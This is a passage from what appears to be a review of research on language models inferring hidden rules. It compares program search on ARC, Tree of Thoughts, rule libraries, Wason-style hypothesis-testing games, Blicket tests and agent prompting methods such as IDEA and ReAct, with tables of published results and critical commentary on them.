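| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

Using half the attempts for revisions added between 6.5 and 12.4 points. This is good evidence that seeing what a program got wrong helps more than just trying again. The computation was only roughly equal, because a revision prompt also contains the old program and its outputs. The comparison also doesn't show how much checking helps as a filter, since both versions used it in the vote.

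The 7B model's scores show that extra sampling has a limit. The model solved 1% of puzzles with one program. If it had a 1% chance on every puzzle, the probability of at least one success in N attempts would be 1 − 0.99^N, or 63% after 100 attempts and nearly 100% after 6,000. It actually solved 5.6%. The vote may have missed some correct programs, but for most puzzles the model must almost never have generated one. Even with revisions, its score stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts.

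Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 33.0% and 38.3% with a single program, more than any of the untrained models solved using this search with 6,000 attempts. The search seems to have only partly made up for the untrained models' weaker proposals.

#### Loops around commercial models

Such systems became common on ARC in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the defining theme of that year's competition the "refinement loop", which repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle. The company Poetiq built such a loop around existing models. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), it worked with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so the approach did not depend on one developer's model.

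The scores are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports Poetiq's claim to have beaten the human average of 60% on ARC-AGI-2. IntuitionLabs lists Poetiq's score as 54.0% on the semi-private puzzles, using Gemini 3 Pro. It also lists 52.9% and 54.2% for two versions of GPT-5.2, a newer model that was released the same month and roughly matched the loop. Neither comparison controls for the amount of computation used. The best models now score above 90% on this benchmark, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

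### Tree search without a checker

Running a full Tree of Thoughts does not help a model infer rules if the evaluator is poor. In *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024) compared it with chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, using GPT-4 on 100 ARC puzzles. With Tree of Thoughts, the model divided each puzzle into steps, generated several candidates for each step and chose one by voting. Least-to-most prompting also divides a problem into steps but generates only one candidate for each. The table shows averages over five runs.

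| Method | Correct grid | Correct grid and correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Least-to-most | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 6.2% | 2.4% |

Every chain-of-thought run beat every tree run, though all five runs used the same puzzles. About three in five of the correct grids from both methods came with wrong reasoning.

Lee and colleagues blame errors that accumulate from step to step. Search should reduce this problem, but here the model voted on the steps without running anything on the demonstrations. The tree also kept only the winning candidate, so it could not recover from a bad vote.

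The comparison may have favoured chain-of-thought, because the chain-of-thought prompt supplied the division into steps while the other two methods had to work out their own. It also had no direct-answering condition. Still, the result resembles what Liu and colleagues found on artificial grammars, where Tree of Thoughts barely improved on chain-of-thought. Neither experiment tests a tree whose evaluator runs candidate rules.

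### When accurate feedback is not enough

Gandarela, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, gave a model accurate feedback on a harder kind of rule. The model received facts about unnamed relations and examples of pairs for which a target relation did or did not hold, and had to write a set of logical rules for the target. A simple rule of this kind is that two different people are siblings if they share a parent.

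An interpreter for the logic language Prolog ran the rules and reported which examples they got wrong. It also reported summary scores, including

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of predicted cases that are true and recall is the share of true cases that the rules predict. The model had up to four attempts. The data also contained irrelevant facts and gaps, at rates of 10%, 20% or 30%.

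GPT-4o did about as well overall as Popper, a conventional program for learning logical rules. Averaged over the seven published categories, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.67 and Popper's was 0.71 with the cleanest data, compared with 0.39 and 0.35 with the noisiest. Each category had only five datasets at each noise level, so small differences could be due to chance.

Scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell with additional rounds, with no significant gain beyond the third. GPT-4o also scored lower than Popper at every noise level on chains, the simplest structures in the test, in which one relation depends on a second, which depends on a third, and so on. One possible reason is that the feedback identified wrong conclusions about the target relation but not the faulty link in the chain.

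### Building a library of rules

Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, collected rules from many questions, so that a model could reuse them. In their method, Hypotheses-to-Theories, the model answers training questions and states each rule it uses, such as "in base 9, 5 + 6 = 12". A program counts how often each rule appears and how often the final answer is right when it does. The rule's confidence is then

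confidence = correct answers with the rule ÷ all answers with the rule.

Rules that appear often enough and have high enough confidence go into a library, which the model consults on new questions.

This check is less direct than running a rule on examples, because one wrong step can spoil an answer even if the other rules used were correct. But it can work over many questions. Suppose a question needs the rule being checked and two others, and the model gets each of those two right 80% of the time. If the rule being checked is correct, the answer will be correct 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If it is wrong, the answer will be correct only when another error cancels it out.

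The table shows the accuracy of chain-of-thought with worked examples, before and after adding the library. The CLUTRR questions are about how two family members are related, and the arithmetic questions use bases 9, 11 and 16.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with library | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with library | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 50.6% | 64.3% | 21.2% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
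| Arithmetic | 57.4% | 78.4% | 20.8% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| List Functions | 57.4% | 76.1% | 28.1% | 46.6% | 58.0% |

The content of the rules mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the conclusions of the rules in GPT-4's library with random ones, accuracy fell to 9.9% on CLUTRR and 23.7% on arithmetic, far below the scores without a library. Even with GPT-4's rules, GPT-3.5 improved little at arithmetic, apparently because it kept relying on ordinary decimal sums.

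For List Functions, the method is closer to hypothesis search because each task has its own rule. The program checked rules on pairs the model had not seen when proposing them, which offers some protection against patches. In the list puzzle, adding an exception for lists that start with 43 would not help the rule "drop the first three numbers" on a new list where the first 0 comes fifth.

However, the model proposed rules from 20 different splits of the data for each list task, while the baseline wrote only one chain, so the gain combines the effects of checking and extra sampling. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the library with direct answering. They expect the method to work only where the model already gets at least about 20% of training questions right and a few hundred rules cover most of the task.

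### Training models to infer rules

Training can improve the proposals. Pourcel and colleagues used the failed programs from their search as training data. A wrong program is still a correct solution to a different puzzle, one whose outputs match what the program produces. For example, "drop the first three numbers" solves the list puzzle if the second output is changed from [22] to [83, 0, 22]. They trained the models on these relabelled puzzles and on successful revisions, then continued training on the test puzzles without showing the models the answers.

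With the same 6,000 attempts per puzzle, training raised the share of puzzles the 7B model solved from 14.3% to 36.3%, a larger gain than it got from revisions. That comparison leaves out the computation spent on training and on the earlier searches. Combining the votes of all five trained models solved 52% of the puzzles. At least one program gave the correct output for 57.25%, so some failures came from choosing the wrong candidate.

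*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, from October 2026, compares training with prompting on puzzles that combine images and text. It used a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and no outside program checked the model's rules when it answered. The table gives average accuracy over eight tests.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompt to think before answering | 22.7% |
| The same, with worked examples of rule inference | 31.4% |
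| Prompt to state the rule and apply it | 40.3% |
| Direct answering | 49.7% |
| Trained to answer directly | 60.1% |
| Trained to think, with rewards for correct answers | 68.2% |
| Trained with examples of explicit rule inference, then rewards | 72.3% |

The paper reports the three prompting results separately for two benchmarks. The averages here weight each benchmark by its number of tests (five and three). The same weighting reproduces the published 72.3% for the fully trained model.

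Asking for an explicit rule nearly doubled the score of the basic thinking prompt, but the result was still nine points below direct answering. Training made a much larger difference. To prepare the training examples, *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* used a larger model to reason about text descriptions of the images. It kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and stated a rule that a judge model considered consistent with the true one. This check is stricter than testing whether a rule fits the demonstrations, but it requires knowing the true rule.

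Most of the improvement came from rewarding the model for correct answers after thinking, which brought it to 68.2%. The full method, with the rule examples, added only about four points. On one of the eight tests, which uses pictures of clocks, the version without the rule examples scored slightly higher (77.4% against 76.0%).

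## Discovering a rule by choosing one's own tests

In the tasks below, the model can propose a new case and get back the hidden rule's result, which running a candidate rule on the demonstrations cannot provide. This is the ReAct loop with real observations, and success depends partly on which cases the model proposes.

### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. They proposed other sets of three numbers (triples), learned whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they felt ready. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". As Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Failing to Falsify*, only six people got the rule right on their first announcement, although 21 eventually found it.

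A typical player suspects "even numbers rising by 2", tries 8-10-12, learns that it fits the rule and grows more confident. Trying 8-10-12 is a positive test because it should pass if the player's hypothesis is right, whereas a negative test is one that should fail. The six people who were right the first time made 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, while the others made 0.24. The preference for positive tests became known as confirmation bias.

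Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that positive testing is not always a mistake, because a positive test can also expose a wrong guess. Whether it does depends on how the guess relates to the rule. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, work through the possible relations, and the table gives numerical examples of three of them.

| Player's guess | Hidden rule | Positive test | Negative test |
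|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by 2 (too narrow) | Increasing | 8-10-12 fits, as every positive test will | 1-2-3 fits, so the guess is wrong |
| Increasing (too broad) | Even numbers rising by 2 | 1-2-3 doesn't fit, so the guess is wrong | 6-4-2 doesn't fit, and no negative test will |
| All even (overlapping) | Increasing | 6-4-2 doesn't fit, so the guess is wrong | 1-2-3 fits, so the guess is wrong |

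The triple 1-2-3 is a negative test in the first row and a positive test in the second. In both rows it shows that the guess is wrong, because the guess and the rule disagree about it. A negative test can also be uninformative. In the first row, 3-2-1 fits neither the guess nor the rule, so the player learns nothing about whether the guess is too narrow.

Players don't know which row they are in. Wason's opening example suggests rules much narrower than the real one, which is why negative tests were so useful in his experiment.

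### Number rules with two kinds of guidance

Jhaveri and colleagues turned this into a test for language models, using 16 rules in four groups. Each starting triple fits all four rules in its group. For example, (−1, −81, −91) fits "all end in 1", "all negative", "descending" and "the third number is the smallest". Each group had five starting triples, and pairing each triple with each of the group's four rules gave 80 games. On each turn, up to a limit of 45, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and was told whether the triple fitted the rule.

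The model got no feedback on its guesses. A game counted as solved if any guess matched the rule, even if the model later abandoned it, so the scores are a generous measure of whether the model knew the rule.

The two kinds of guidance came from research on helping people with Wason's task:

- **Think-in-Opposites** tells the model to pick one feature of the example and try a triple with the opposite feature. If the new triple still fits, that feature is probably irrelevant.
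- **Dual-Goal** calls triples that fit "DAX" and all others "MED", and asks for a rule for each. The environment then replies "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no.

The paper counts eleven models, but three of them are the same Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched on and off. The table shows the percentage of games solved.

| Model | No guidance | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
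| *Without thinking mode* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 29 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| Average | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| *With thinking mode* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 48 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama-70B version | 35 | 46 | 50 |
| QwQ-32B | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 78 | 78 |
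| Average | 42 | 55 | 57 |

The paper's summary reports that guidance raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the thinking-mode models alone. Across all eleven settings, the average rose from about 32% to 39%.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether the differences could be due to chance by randomly swapping the results with and without guidance within each pair of matching games, 50,000 times. In models using thinking mode, the gains of 12 points from Think-in-Opposites and 15 from Dual-Goal were far too large to be due to chance. In models without it, Think-in-Opposites still produced a gain of about 6 points (p = 0.003), but Dual-Goal produced a loss of 6 (p = 0.007).

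#### Lucky first guesses

Some of these successes were first guesses, which the model makes before any test. Each triple is paired with four different rules, so a first guess can be expected to be right at most a quarter of the time. Qwen3-32B without thinking mode guessed the rule first time in 22.5% of games and found it after testing in only another 10%. GPT-4o without guidance solved nine games, all on the first guess. In the other 71 games, it ran 45 tests in total and never found the rule.

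Leaving out correct first guesses makes the split clearer. Without thinking mode, models found the rule after at least one test in 7% of games with no guidance, 14% with Think-in-Opposites and 5% with Dual-Goal. With thinking mode, the figures were 32%, 46% and 47%, respectively.

First guesses also partly explain why Dual-Goal hurt Qwen3-32B so badly with thinking mode off. The model failed 18 of the 26 games it had solved without guidance, and a drop in correct first guesses, from 18 to 8, accounts for ten of those losses. Having to write two rules in an unfamiliar vocabulary, with no room to think first, probably made the guesses themselves worse, since poor choice of tests cannot explain the drop.

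### The same models with thinking mode on and off

The Qwen3 results are a cleaner test of long reasoning than most of the comparisons on static hidden-rule games, because those compared different models. Jhaveri and colleagues also ran the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists devised for children. Some of the objects in a room activate a machine. The model chooses which objects to place on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and must identify both the objects that activate it and the rule for turning it on (any of them, all of them or exactly one).

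The table gives the percentage of games solved without guidance. The last row compares Llama-3.3-70B with the version that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Model | Number rules: off | Number rules: on | Blickets: off | Blickets: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 34 | 25 | 50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 41 | 64 | 57 |
| Llama-70B | 21 | 35 | 78 | 41 |

Long reasoning helped every model find number rules, but Jin et al. found that reasoning models did worse on chess rules. One difference is that in the number task the model can gather more evidence when a guess fails, whereas a chess transcript may fit several rules however long the model thinks.

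In the Blicket games, the advantage did not hold for every model. The smaller Qwen3 models gained more than 20 points, Qwen3-32B lost 7, and the Llama model trained to reason scored 37 points below the ordinary one. With 192 games per model, the 37-point difference is far too large to be chance, but it may not be due to longer thinking alone, because further training also changes a model in other ways.

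Without guidance, thinking mode lowered the share of negative tests on number rules from 33% to 12% for Qwen3-32B and from 42% to 16% for Qwen3-14B, so it did not work by making the models more sceptical of their guesses. Both still solved more games, presumably because they drew better conclusions from the answers they got.

The effect of guidance again depended on whether a model had thinking mode. On the Blicket test, Think-in-Opposites added about 9 points on average for models with thinking mode and practically nothing for the others. Jhaveri and colleagues did not try Dual-Goal on this test, because a set of active objects and a rule has no obvious opposite.

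The program deleted the models' long reasoning after each turn and kept only the stated guess, the test and the result, whereas ReAct keeps every thought in the context. The models therefore had to work out again what earlier tests implied, and might have done better if they could still see their earlier reasoning.

### Are negative tests what helps?

FALSIFYBENCH replaces numbers with categories of things. In one game, the player sees "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and must discover that the rule is "animals". The examples always come from a category narrower than the rule, here vertebrates. A player who guesses "vertebrates" won't learn that the guess is too narrow by naming fish and birds, but would by naming three insects.

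Bertolazzi and colleagues ran 100 such games with each of 12 models. Players had up to 20 turns per game. On each turn they could run a test or guess the rule, and they learned whether a guess was right. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of its games, and GPT-OSS-120B came second with 68%. The best model without long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano solved only 12%.

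Across the 12 models, those that relied more on positive tests solved fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without long reasoning. In a regression over all 1,200 games, a drop from 66% to 27% positive tests was associated with roughly five times the odds of success.

Each model also acted as the oracle that answered the player's tests, so a poor model might have misled itself with wrong answers. This seems to have mattered little, since most oracles agreed with a human annotator 85% to 95% of the time and, in the regression, oracle errors had no clear effect on success.

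The correlation does not show that negative tests caused the wins. The models differ in size and training, and a strong model may be better at both choosing tests and interpreting the results. The games also favour negative tests by design, since nearly every model's guess was too narrow on more than half of its turns.

GPT-5.2-Chat also proposed a rule about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a", at some point in 92% of the games it lost. Negative tests can eliminate such rules without revealing the right one. These proposals may be partly a result of losing rather than a cause, because a losing player has more turns to try far-fetched rules.

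Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence about cause, because they changed the prompt and kept the model and the games the same. With thinking mode on, both kinds of guidance raised the share of negative tests as well as the success rate. For Qwen3-32B, Dual-Goal raised the share of negative tests from 12% to 44%. But two further results suggest that the prompts also affected something besides the choice of tests.

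The first is a breakdown by kind of rule. The averages below cover the six thinking-mode models and imply slightly fewer successes overall than the main results do.

| Kind of rule | No guidance | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and gaps | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| Odd and even | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Positive and negative | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Multiples, primes, cubes, last digits | 65% | 71% | 57% |

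Most of Dual-Goal's gain came from rules about positive and negative numbers, so Jhaveri and colleagues' conclusion that the effects are not concentrated in one kind of rule is true only of Think-in-Opposites. Perhaps describing the triples that do not fit makes the model notice the signs. Dual-Goal made the models worse on the last group, which includes narrow rules like "all cubes". When the rule is narrow, a guess is more likely to be too broad, and a positive test can expose the error. The loss is therefore roughly what Klayman and Ha's argument predicts.

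The second result comes from an experiment in which Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 equally likely rules and only four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests for the two larger models. Their success rates hardly changed, staying at 79% for the 14B model and rising from 77% to 79% for the 32B model. The 8B model's success rate rose from 69% to 78%.

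The larger models still had room to improve. Four yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 16 possibilities, so well-chosen tests could in principle have identified nearly all the rules. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the simpler game left less scope for a good strategy. Another possibility is that, in the original game, thinking of opposites helped the models come up with rules they had not considered, which they did not need to do when given a list.

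Counting negative tests is a rough measure of how good the tests are. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) instead measures how much each experiment should teach the player, in a game where agents build visual scenes to discover a hidden rule. By that measure, agents based on vision-language models proposed less informative scenes than a program that generated scenes at random. People did better, particularly on complex rules.

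### Training the advice into a model

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the guidance unnecessary. They collected 72,000 test turns from games played with Think-in-Opposites, replaced the guided prompt with the plain one, and trained Qwen3 models to produce the same replies. The rules in the training games differed from those in the evaluation but were often similar ("ascending" and "descending", for example).

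Training Qwen3-32B on its own guided replies raised its success rate on new number rules from 41% to 64%, about what the prompt had achieved. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 21% to 35% with the same method, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. The 8B model did better when trained on the 32B model's replies, reaching 44% with unguided replies and 59% with guided ones. Guidance therefore added about 15 percentage points beyond the benefit of a stronger teacher.

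The habit carried over only partly to other tasks. On the Blicket test, training raised the 32B model's score from 57% to 77%, but the untrained model reached 86% when given the advice. The 8B model's gain of 2 points could easily be chance. In mathematics, the smaller model benefited more. Jhaveri and colleagues told the models when an answer was wrong and let them try again up to five times. Training raised the 8B model's final score from 33% to 60% on the 2025 AIME and from 30% to 40% on a harder set of problems, while the 32B model's gains were too small to be significant. These final scores include problems solved at the first attempt, so they measure more than the ability to correct a mistake.

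### A prescribed cycle against plain ReAct

*IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) prescribes a cycle of reasoning. The agent writes down a hypothesis that would explain what it has seen (abduction), plans how to test or use it (deduction), and revises it when new results arrive (induction). The study compared this agent with a ReAct agent, which reasoned about its memories before each action but did not have to keep an explicit hypothesis or plan.

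The 300 puzzles were of three kinds. In the first, the agent chose inputs to functions and had to work out their unknown coefficients. In the second, it had to find the code to a locked door. Each digit of the code was the number of paintings of a certain type and colour. In the third, it combined strings of letters in a "reactor" with a hidden rule and had to produce a target string. Under one rule, AB + CDE gives CDABE. The table shows success rates with GPT-4o.

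| Player | Functions | Escape room | Reactor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 62% | 45% | 23% | 43.3% |
| IDEA agent | 73% | 51% | 27% | 50.3% |
| Agent told the rule | 77% | 91% | 30% | 66.0% |
| People | 66% | 56% | 68% | 63.3% |

The cycle also raised Llama-3-70B's score from 19.7% to 29.0%. He et al. describe the gains as about 10% for three models, but GPT-3.5's score rose by only 2 points. Gemma-7B, which solved almost nothing even when it was given the rules, did not improve.

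An agent can gain more from better guidance when its main difficulty is discovering the rule rather than using it. In the escape room, telling GPT-4o the rule raised its success rate to 91%, so discovering the rule was the hard part. In the reactor puzzles, it solved only 30% even when told the rule, so better experiments could hardly improve its results.

Besides having different instructions, the IDEA agent could make extra calls to the model, because writing and revising hypotheses did not count towards the 15-action limit that both agents had. Hints about the puzzles in its instructions do not explain its gain over ReAct, though. On half of the puzzles, He and colleagues replaced instructions such as "hypothesize the actual forms of each function" with ones that would suit any task. The IDEA agent then scored 50.0%, compared with 45.3% with the specific instructions and 34.3% for ReAct.

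The agents made good first guesses but revised them poorly. Graduate students who examined the hypotheses judged GPT-4o's first one correct about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for people's. But 40% of people's revisions improved on the previous hypothesis, while fewer than 20% of the models' did. Models often failed to detect that a result contradicted their hypothesis, and continued with it.

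### Acting on a rule in a text game

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) designed *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a text game in which a player reads accounts of earlier adventures and must then defeat a guardian. In one version, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon needed and its role determines the colour. A "ranger" requires a colossal weapon and a "berserker" a grey one, so a guardian that is both requires a colossal grey one. In other versions, the rule determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

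The player can identify the rule from the accounts alone, without experimenting. However, a wrong choice wastes a whole journey, and the only feedback is that the attempt failed.

The score is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency between 0 and 1,

efficiency = (n/t − 1) ÷ (n − 1),

where n is the number of attempts that trying every option would take and t is the number the player used. With n = 5, success at the first attempt scores 1, at the second 0.375 and at the third about 0.17. (The paper's own example gives 0.42 for the third, apparently by mistake.)

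Zheng, Misra and colleagues compared four kinds of guidance. In ReAct, the model had to state its hypothesis, its evidence and the reason for its next action. In Hypothesis Refinement, it had to propose several rules, check them against the accounts and choose one. IDEA used the cycle described above, with a revision after each failed attempt, and ACE built a list of lessons from failures. The table averages the published scores over four tasks of each type.

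| Guidance | GPT-5.4-mini: weapons | GPT-5.4-mini: steps | Qwen3.5-27B: weapons | Qwen3.5-27B: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| ACE | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Hypothesis Refinement | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| IDEA | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

IDEA improved the score by 0.097 on average, while ReAct barely changed it (−0.004). Even without guidance, the model acted in the environment, received the results and wrote a brief reason for each action, so the comparison tests only the effect of ReAct's extra written thoughts. Like the placebo experiments in ALFWorld, it does not measure the value of real observations.

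The result for Hypothesis Refinement is more surprising. In Qiu and colleagues' original method, an interpreter checked the rules, but in *HERO'S JOURNEY* the method was a single prompt and the model had to check them itself. It still nearly doubled Qwen3.5-27B's score on the weapon tasks, whereas Jin et al.'s template, which also told models to propose and verify rules, added only a few points. *HERO'S JOURNEY* limited each reply to 512 tokens, so the guidance may have prompted reasoning that a reasoning model with a larger budget would do without being told to.

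None of the methods reliably helped with the step tasks. Seven human players averaged about 0.60 on those and 0.68 on the weapon tasks, so people found the two types similarly hard.

Part of the difficulty was in acting rather than in finding the rule. When Zheng, Misra and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini directly which weapon or step it needed, its accuracy was 0.10 higher than its game score on the weapon tasks and 0.27 higher on the step tasks. The game gives some credit for second and third attempts, so if anything the comparison understates the loss. On the step tasks, Qwen3.5-27B instead scored 0.11 higher in the game, where it could learn from failed attempts.

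### Knowing when to stop testing

A player who can choose tests must also decide when the evidence is good enough. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, measured this with a one-player version of the card game Eleusis. The model plays one card at a time and learns whether a secret rule, such as "colours must alternate", accepts it. A correct guess ends the round and scores

31 − turns taken − 2 × wrong guesses.

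A model that guesses correctly on turn 11 after one mistake therefore scores 18. Each of 12 models played 78 rounds, three for each of 26 rules. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 17.0, Kimi K2 16.2 and GPT-5.2 about 15. Louapre ran only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, at two reasoning levels. The high level used many more tokens but raised its score only slightly, from about 13 to 14.0.

All the models were overconfident. When they reported being 80% sure of a rule, they were often right only about 20% of the time. This usually led them to guess too early. GPT-5.2 instead waited too long. It made only 0.28 wrong guesses per round, but it kept testing for an average of 3.5 turns after it had the right rule. Louapre also rescored the games as if the models had guessed every turn without penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 would then have averaged 20.5 points, so it lost 3.5 points to poor timing.

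A program can at least reject proposed rules that contradict the existing evidence. In *Schema* (2026), the agent writes its theory of an unknown environment as code, runs it against everything it has observed, and uses it to plan the next experiment. When two theories fit the past observations, the agent can look for an experiment for which they predict different results. The agent solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a set of games with hidden rules.
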